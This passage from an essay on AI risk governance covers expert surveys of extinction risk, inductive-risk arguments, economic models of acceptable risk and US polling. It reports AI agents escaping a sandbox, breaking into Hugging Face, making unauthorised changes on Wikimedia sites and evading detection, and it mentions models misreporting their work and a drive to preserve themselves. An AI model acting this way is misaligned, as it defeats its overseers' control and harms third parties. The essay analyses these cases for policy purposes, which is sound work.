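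This explanation doesn't require the agents to be conscious or malicious, but it does describe a loss of control, because OpenAI wanted them to stay in the sandbox and for a time could not keep them there. An agent can harm a software company without intending to, simply by trying to score well on a test. LeCun may be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in, but outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI to do that engineering.

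The Breakthrough writers compare such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers deliberately push until they fail. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. The comparison is useful because testing agents with their safeguards off reveals little about how often a released product would misbehave. But a test should not endanger people who haven't agreed to take part, and Hugging Face had not agreed to this test.

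The break-ins are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. To wipe out humanity, an AI would need a way to kill people almost everywhere and to keep going while people tried to stop it. The agents showed that they could find software flaws, work together and evade detection for a few days, but not that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down or do without human-run computers and power stations. Nothing they did suggested that they aimed to kill anyone.

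AI Central's *Profitable Panic* reports that OpenAI agents made unauthorised changes on Wikimedia sites and may have contributed to a partial outage, but did not alter any content that the public sees. The newsletter presents the limited damage as a reason for calm. It is reassuring about these agents, but it does not show what more capable agents could do, especially if they gained access to the systems of a hospital or a power grid.

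The break-ins should therefore make people more worried about temporary losses of control, and perhaps somewhat more worried about lasting ones. How much they should change estimates of the chance of extinction depends on later steps in the argument, which these incidents did not test. A regulator can require secure sandboxes and quick reporting of escapes without settling that question.

### What the critics imply about who should decide

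Cremer and Kemp would let specialists estimate risks but give ordinary citizens power over which risks to take and which remedies to accept. On their view, an expert agency would be a poor choice if the same narrow community set its goals and staffed it. Critics concerned with present harms would also want workers, patients and people facing discrimination to help choose which dangers the agency covers. Bogen's independent testers could check developers' claims about both present and catastrophic harms, provided the law specified what they should do with a bad result.

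Sceptics disagree more among themselves. If LeCun is right, engineers can deal with most of the danger, and governments have little reason to create a new authority to judge whether a model threatens humanity. Developers would then decide on most releases, so the public would depend on their engineering and on their judgment that the worst dangers are remote.

New Humanist argues that governments should act through laws that people can debate in public, challenge and reverse. It praises much of the EU AI Act but says the Act should have had expiry dates to force a proper rethink. If Congress gave an official the power to stop dangerous models, it could likewise make each order expire after 30 days unless a court renewed it. The official could act quickly against a model like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but would soon have to justify the order to a court.

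## Is "too dangerous" a finding or a value judgement

If "too dangerous" were simply a fact about a model, experts could decide it with little help from legislatures or citizens' assemblies. Many supporters of expert agencies accept that how much risk to allow depends on values, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons. Some philosophers go further and say that values also matter earlier, when a scientist decides whether the evidence is strong enough to call something dangerous. They call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

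### How much evidence is enough?

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argues that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

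Suppose tests put the chance that an AI model is dangerous at 10%, and the developer must either release it or hold it back. Holding back a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of *k* units. If the chance of danger is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *k* from releasing and 1 − *p* from holding. Holding is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*), which at 10% means whenever *k* is above 9.

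| Cost of a missed danger | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of holding | Hold if the chance of danger is above | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a false alarm | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1/5, or 20% | Release |
| 20 times a false alarm | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1/21, or about 4.8% | Hold |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the decision reverses. At a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm should hold the model back. That ratio depends partly on facts, such as how many people an epidemic would kill and how many patients a delayed medicine would have saved. But someone also has to decide how to weigh those deaths against each other, and whether it matters that the patients hoped to benefit from AI while the epidemic's victims may never have used it. OpenAI's decision to act once it "could not rule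 out" a Critical rating for Astra fits the view that a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

Researchers make a similar choice in routine statistics. By using the usual 5% significance level, they accept that they will report an effect about one time in twenty when none exists. This threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how often they miss a real danger. In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI gave novices no statistically significant advantage. A scientist who wants to avoid exaggerating can reasonably stop there, but a regulator worried about epidemics would also want to know how large an advantage the trial could have missed.

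### Could scientists just report the probability?

Rudner argued that even scientists who only report the 10% and let someone else decide what to do about it have judged the evidence sufficient to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs more assurance that the vaccine is safe than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey, so a scientist who simply declares it safe cannot serve both. This is a good reason for AI testers to publish probabilities as well as verdicts.

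Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her reasons are practical and concern the form in which advisers have to report their results. For example, an adviser might have to sum up a 10% chance for a minister in a word or two. "Unlikely" and "a serious possibility" are both fair descriptions, but the minister may well react to them differently.

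Values can also affect the probability itself. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed studies of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while not counting them makes a missed danger more likely. AI testers face the same problem when a model misreports what it has done and they must decide whether to record a deception or a mistake. Their decisions determine the rate of deception they report.

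Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values can influence how much evidence a scientist demands but cannot replace evidence. Neither a developer's need for revenue nor a campaigner's fear is evidence of how dangerous a model is. Testers can publish their borderline cases and show how counting them differently would change the result.

### Questions that science cannot answer

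Some factual questions cannot be answered by any practical experiment. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called them "trans-science" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). One of his examples was the effects of very low doses of radiation. Extrapolating from higher doses suggested that a particular dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, but confirming this directly would have taken about eight billion mice. Measuring the rate of very rare reactor accidents could mean running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

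Weinberg thought scientists should say clearly where their science ended, because beyond that point they had no special right to decide for the public. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is a clear case of what he called trans-science, because it is a factual question but nobody can repeat the experiment and count the results. How much of that chance to accept is a separate question, which no experiment could answer even in principle.

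The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer that kind of question with data. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so researchers could infer people's standards from the risks they already accepted. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimates of the benefits. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. By this standard, an AI model that endangers people who never chose to use it would have to be far safer than a voluntary activity with similar benefits.

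Later researchers challenged both the number and the method. Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results were very sensitive to his assumptions. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought many of the existing risks were too high, so people did not necessarily find a risk acceptable just because they had lived with it. The study also suggested that voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with control, familiarity, fairness and the potential for catastrophe. Its sample was small and local, so it is better evidence against Starr's assumption than a guide to what everyone wants.

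Even if Starr's approach perfectly measured what dangers people tolerate, it would not establish which dangers anyone may impose on them, since people might tolerate a danger only because they do not know about it or cannot escape it.

### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 responses. The mean was much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

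AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can double the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose less, which is a reason not to conclude that researchers had become twice as worried.

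AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. About 10% of those invited replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the group drew its sample. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question, while AI Impacts responds that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

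Estimates are much higher in samples of people already interested in the danger. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a similar question was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The organisers of the interviews had found most of the interviewees through personal contacts and said the group was not representative.

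Two people can also give the same number and mean different things. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI Impacts question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Hubinger's estimate is therefore much more alarming than the researchers' median of 10%.

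Estimates of smaller disasters depend just as much on definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave only a 62% chance of a single event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, even though the death threshold is lower and the period much longer. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because many of the 24 risks overlap and the definitions differ. Still, a regulator could justify very different policies depending on which panel it consulted.

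Researchers who agree that the danger is real may also want different things. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said a faster pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one, according to Portfolio. 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

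### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people who worked in or studied machine learning, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think people could simply turn off a badly behaved system. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

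Experts who knew less about safety research were generally less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and the link was often weak. For example, knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of 0.23 with disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in views.

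Field also gave participants one of four short readings and then asked for their views again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show a real effect. Only 87 people completed this part, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether better evidence could change an expert's mind. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study, so their answers may not represent those of safety researchers in general.

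The two groups did agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77% held this view, even though 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

### How much extinction risk would be worth it?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) list individual estimates of p(doom) ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. Without trying to choose between them, they ask how high the probability could be before a well-meaning planner, acting for all humanity, would prefer to do without transformative AI, which they define as AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people.

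In the simplest case, the planner chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover of key decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, as it has historically. With a takeover, everyone dies immediately with probability *p*, and otherwise consumption grows by, say, 30% a year forever. The planner adds up the wellbeing in each future, discounting later years by 3% a year and counting extinction as zero. If *W*₀ is the total without a takeover and *W*ₐ is the total with a takeover that everyone survives, the gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*)*W*ₐ exceeds *W*₀. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is therefore 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ.

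The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Does wellbeing from consumption have a ceiling? | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | No | 45% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% |
| 2 | Yes | About 0.001% |

At the lowest setting, the total wellbeing in the good future is infinite, so even a tiny chance of reaching it outweighs everything else. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, people are already close to the maximum possible wellbeing, so the future without AI is worth 99.72% as much as the best future with it. A sensible planner will not risk losing that to gain the remaining 0.28%.

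A planner who accepted the researchers' median estimate of 10% would go ahead with a risk aversion of 1, where the cutoff is 45%, and refuse with 1.5, where it is 0.28%. The comparison is rough because the survey question also covered a permanent loss of power and did not assume that the harm would happen at once. Still, as in the example with false alarms, people who agree on the probability can make opposite decisions.

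Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find a value above 1. They admit that it is unclear whether such studies are a good guide to how humanity should treat extinction. People might accept a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to everyone, since others will survive them.

The limit depends almost as much on another assumption, the level of consumption at which the planner would consider life no better than extinction. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which is why they are so near the ceiling. If the figure were 50 times, the same formula with a risk aversion of 1.5 would give a limit of about 9%. The 0.28% is therefore not a scientific finding about how much risk is acceptable, though the model does show which judgements lead to which limits.

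An acceptable risk may still be worth reducing. A planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were no transformative AI. But if spending could make the technology safe, that planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction. This supports the rule in nuclear safety that operators must keep reducing even a tolerable risk.

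Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies rather than to a well-meaning planner. They think these people may be unusually willing to gamble with everyone's survival or may feel that competition forces them to. Altman, Amodei and Musk have all mentioned probabilities of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to develop AI.

### What better measurement could settle

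People who want experts to decide can argue that most of the dispute is about facts nobody has measured well yet. Field's two groups disagree about whether people can turn off a badly behaved AI and whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves. Testers can study both questions because they are about how machines behave. As the evidence improves, experts should agree more, and much of the apparent conflict over values may disappear.

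The example with false alarms supports this up to a point. One person withholds a model when the chance of danger is above 20%, and the other when it is above 4.8%. If better tests moved the estimate from 10% to 2%, both would release the model, and if the tests raised it to 30%, both would withhold it. They can agree in these cases without changing their values, because their values lead to different decisions only when the estimate is between 4.8% and 20%.

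Measurement can therefore do most for questions about a model's abilities and safeguards. A larger laboratory trial could show whether AI helps novices much, and repeated attacks can show how often a jailbreak works. Testing could also identify which part of a forecast people disagree about. Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into four chances: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over key decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (*p*₃), and that goals which were right at first later go wrong and cannot be corrected (*p*₄). The total is

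*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50% gets a total of about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, but puts the other three at 30%, 30% and 50%, gets about 20%. Their totals are close, but the same experiment would affect their estimates differently. Evidence that people can keep control of advanced AI would matter more to the first person, who thinks a takeover is fairly likely.

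Testing is much less useful when the acceptable probability is very small. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1% of such cases. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. A person who thinks missing an extinction danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would hold back a model if its probability of causing extinction were above about 0.1%. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would set the threshold lower still. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction that precisely, so for the worst dangers, whether a model is released may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

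Some forecasts about AI can eventually be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. Mathematicians can check a proof, so people will eventually know which experts were closer. But if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to learn from it.

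Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether a company may endanger people who get nothing in return.

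## What the public wants, and how settled its views are

Americans would be among those harmed by a dangerous release, and pollsters asked for their views on AI many times in 2026. The polls covered three separate questions: how much people worry about AI, which rules they would support, and whom they want to make the decisions. A person who is frightened of AI may still oppose government testing because she expects the government to do it badly. It is also possible to want strict tests without having a view on whether Congress, an agency or the companies should write them.

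### Worry

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In early October, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that month, only 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

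These results may reflect similar opinions. Quinnipiac asked about something AI "could potentially" do, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully say they were somewhat concerned, but would probably not call it a high risk. The share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, 38%, is close to the 33% in the ABC poll. None of the three questions asked for a probability, so the answers can't be compared directly with the researchers' median of 10%.

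Sponsors can also choose wording that suits them. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63% said yes. Answering no meant ruling out such uses, which few experts would do, so the result is weak evidence of how likely people think they are.

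The public considers several other dangers likelier than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. In an NBC exit poll in November, cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

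Answers to the same question have changed little over time. Reuters' 62% is close to its August 2025 result, although AI agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls. Either most people had already made up their minds, or they had not followed the news closely.

### Support for rules

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the pollsters, reports that about eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

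Support for particular rules is high but varies with the question. The table compares Quinnipiac's result with two surveys by the polling company Verasight, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) and *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It also includes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington organisation, as reported in the Star-Telegram.

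| Proposal | Who answered, and when | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" (Quinnipiac University) | US adults, September 2026 | 86% |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment (Verasight) | 1,690 US adults, July 2026 | 89% |
| Federal authority to block a risky system (Verasight) | The same 1,690 adults | 80% |
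| A formal government review process before wide release of the most advanced models (Star-Telegram) | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 68% |
| A temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place (Verasight) | 1,509 US adults, July and August 2025 | 67% |

The second and fourth rows describe similar policies, yet support differs by 21 percentage points. One possible reason is that the fourth specifies review by the government, while the second specifies an "independent" review. The pollsters also used different samples and methods, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

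The pause question is a clearer example. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed a pause and asked whether they supported or opposed it. A year later Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted companies to slow down, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Many people who accept a pause in a yes-or-no question probably prefer something milder when they can choose it. That is more likely than support for a pause falling by more than half in a year of AI break-ins.

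Quinnipiac's 86% is weaker evidence than it appears. Unlike the others, its question mentions a cost, but that cost is slower development, and 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most people would not have seen it as a cost. At least 63 of the 86 percentage points must come from people who wanted companies to slow down or stop, even if everyone who opposed the standards or had no opinion wanted that too. A harder test would ask whether people would accept safety standards that delayed a cancer treatment by two years or raised the price of software they use at work.

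Some pollsters ask people to weigh caution about AI against rivalry with China. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Quinnipiac likewise found that 81% put safety before staying ahead, El Balad reports. Yet 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, reports that the public wants to slow AI down but also thinks the United States must develop it faster than China does. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. Poll respondents can hold both views, but a government deciding on a release might have to choose between them.

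### Whom people want in charge

In an early study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked who should manage the risks from advanced AI. They surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. More than half of each group preferred international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the researchers chose technology companies. Voters were warier of national governments than researchers were.

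The international answer combined very different bodies, so a voter who wanted a binding treaty between governments and one who trusted charities more than any government would both have picked it. The researchers who responded may also be unrepresentative, since the team emailed 8,000 and only 1.5% took part.

Later polls that used a different question got different results. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. These results could support a headline that voters prefer industry to any other overseer, or one that 61% want some part of government to oversee AI. With a sample of this size, the gaps between the top three are too small to rank them reliably.

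Fox took a different approach in May 2026 and asked 1,002 voters how much responsibility each body should have. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54% wanted the industry to have a great deal, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. People could name more than one, and many evidently did. CBS News also found that people want companies and government to share the job. Sharing it could mean that Congress writes the rules and developers apply them, as OpenAI proposes, or that a public agency must approve each model before release.

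The May poll also shows that support for international control is less certain than the 2024 study suggested. Voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The two results do not contradict each other, because someone could believe that an international body ought to manage the risk and still not want Washington to make the concessions to other governments that a treaty would require.

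Americans distrust most of those who might decide whether an AI model is too dangerous. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's 2026 survey, 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. But in January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023 (Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026)).

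Most people still want the government to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is consistent with doubts about the government's ability, because a person may think it regulates badly but that nobody else can do it. Holding both views may explain why proposals for "independent" standards and reviews are so popular. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

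### Few people put AI first

People may hold an opinion sincerely without letting it affect how they vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, whose company Cygnal polls for Republicans, found after the midterms that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But in another exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor. A voter can call several issues major factors and still say the cost of living decided her vote. The 1% is therefore the better estimate of how many people will vote against a politician over AI alone, while the larger figure better indicates how many a politician might annoy by ignoring it.

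Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of fear of dangerous models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar where Buchanan spoke that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI." He said they felt the world was changing too fast and that they had less and less control over it.

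AI was a low priority in Europe as well, at least in 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026, so Europeans may care more about AI now.

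Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, politicians and interest groups largely determine the policy. This would help explain why Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law despite large public majorities for regulation. Legislators risk little by going against the majority on an issue that decides few people's votes.

### Jobs and children, not extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want more people to demand regulation, so they tested messages about AI's dangers on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

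They suggest several psychological reasons. People tend to avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent can imagine a chatbot harming her child, but not a superintelligent system taking over the world. Online searches fit this pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI.

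A message test measures what moves people to act, which may differ from what they believe. Someone might think extinction would be far worse than unemployment but see nothing useful they could do about it. This could be why 73% of Americans express concern about human survival when a pollster raises it, yet messages about survival do not mobilise them. The test also took place before AI agents had broken into real companies, and those break-ins might have made a loss of control easier to imagine.

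Given this result, legislators who responded only to what mobilises voters would spend their time on jobs and children's safety. They might neglect a rare epidemic that could kill a million people, and voters might not object until it happened. Supporters of an expert agency can use this to argue for delegation, since an agency with a duty to prevent large disasters would have to prepare for them whether or not the public was thinking about them.

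### An hour at Harvard

If most people have thought little about catastrophic risk, hearing the arguments might change their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a small test of this. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator for 35, and took questions for another 13. Of the attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

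The survey adapted AI Impacts' question about human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and told people to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

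How much people changed their estimates depended on what they already knew. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, although they had heard only about an hour of discussion. Most of the public probably resembles the newcomers more than the experts, so this is some evidence that public estimates of the risk are easy to change. The pattern also fits Field's study, in which a short reading barely changed the views of people who already worked on machine learning.

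The evidence is weak, however. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the sample already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, the group of newcomers was tiny, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study did not test whether the change lasted. It also did not test whether an hour with a sceptic such as Yann LeCun would have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction, which a government would need to know before treating their new estimates as settled.

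### What a poll can authorise

According to these polls, safety standards and independent review would be popular, and most Americans would not object to slower progress. Opponents of regulation therefore cannot credibly claim that the public is against it. In the Reuters poll, majorities of both parties supported stricter government regulation (80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans).

The polls do not show what the rules should contain. Four in five people want the government to be able to block a "risky" system, but OpenAI and a strict regulator could both agree with that and still disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Pollsters did not ask people to choose a limit on the chance of a disaster, or to say what they would give up to enforce it. They could ask, but people who had never considered the matter might answer almost at random, or follow whichever example was in the question.

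Leaving the decision to developers alone is the least popular of the rival views. People distrust the companies' leaders and want someone to check their work. But this distrust is not evidence that developers misjudge their models, and many people still want the industry to carry much of the responsibility. An independent expert body is the most popular option, though perhaps partly because "independent" is vague. One person may picture a regulator like ONR, and another an industry-funded body like the Standards Authority. Nobody knows whether support would last if an agency withheld a product that millions of people wanted.

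Supporters of elected control can cite the large majorities who want government action, but they also have to address the public's low confidence in the government's ability to act effectively. AP and NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. None of the polls offered a citizens' assembly as an option, so they don't directly support one. They do give supporters of assemblies a reason to try one, since its members would have weeks to consider trade-offs that the polls left out.

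Critics of the focus on catastrophe are right that most people worry more about hacking and jobs, which supports giving any new agency a wider remit. But almost three-quarters of Americans are also concerned about human survival, so that concern is not confined to a few researchers and donors. Polls cannot confirm or refute LeCun's claim that the danger is exaggerated.

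## Has safety governance been insulated from democratic input

Critics say executives and officials decide in private how to handle dangerous AI models, even though most of the public wants stricter rules. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes "backroom meetings" whose participants face no political accountability for their decisions.

Five tests make it easier to check whether safety governance has been insulated from democratic input. The public should be able to see the evidence about a model's dangers and comment on it before anyone decides. Elected representatives should set the threshold for what is too dangerous, and someone voters can remove from office should be able to stop a release. People who disagree with the decision should be able to contest it afterwards.

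Few industries pass all five tests for every product. For example, nobody holds a public consultation before each new car goes on sale, but American carmakers must meet standards that the public could comment on before the regulator adopted them. The table applies the tests to the release of a frontier model at the end of 2026.

| Test | US federal government | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
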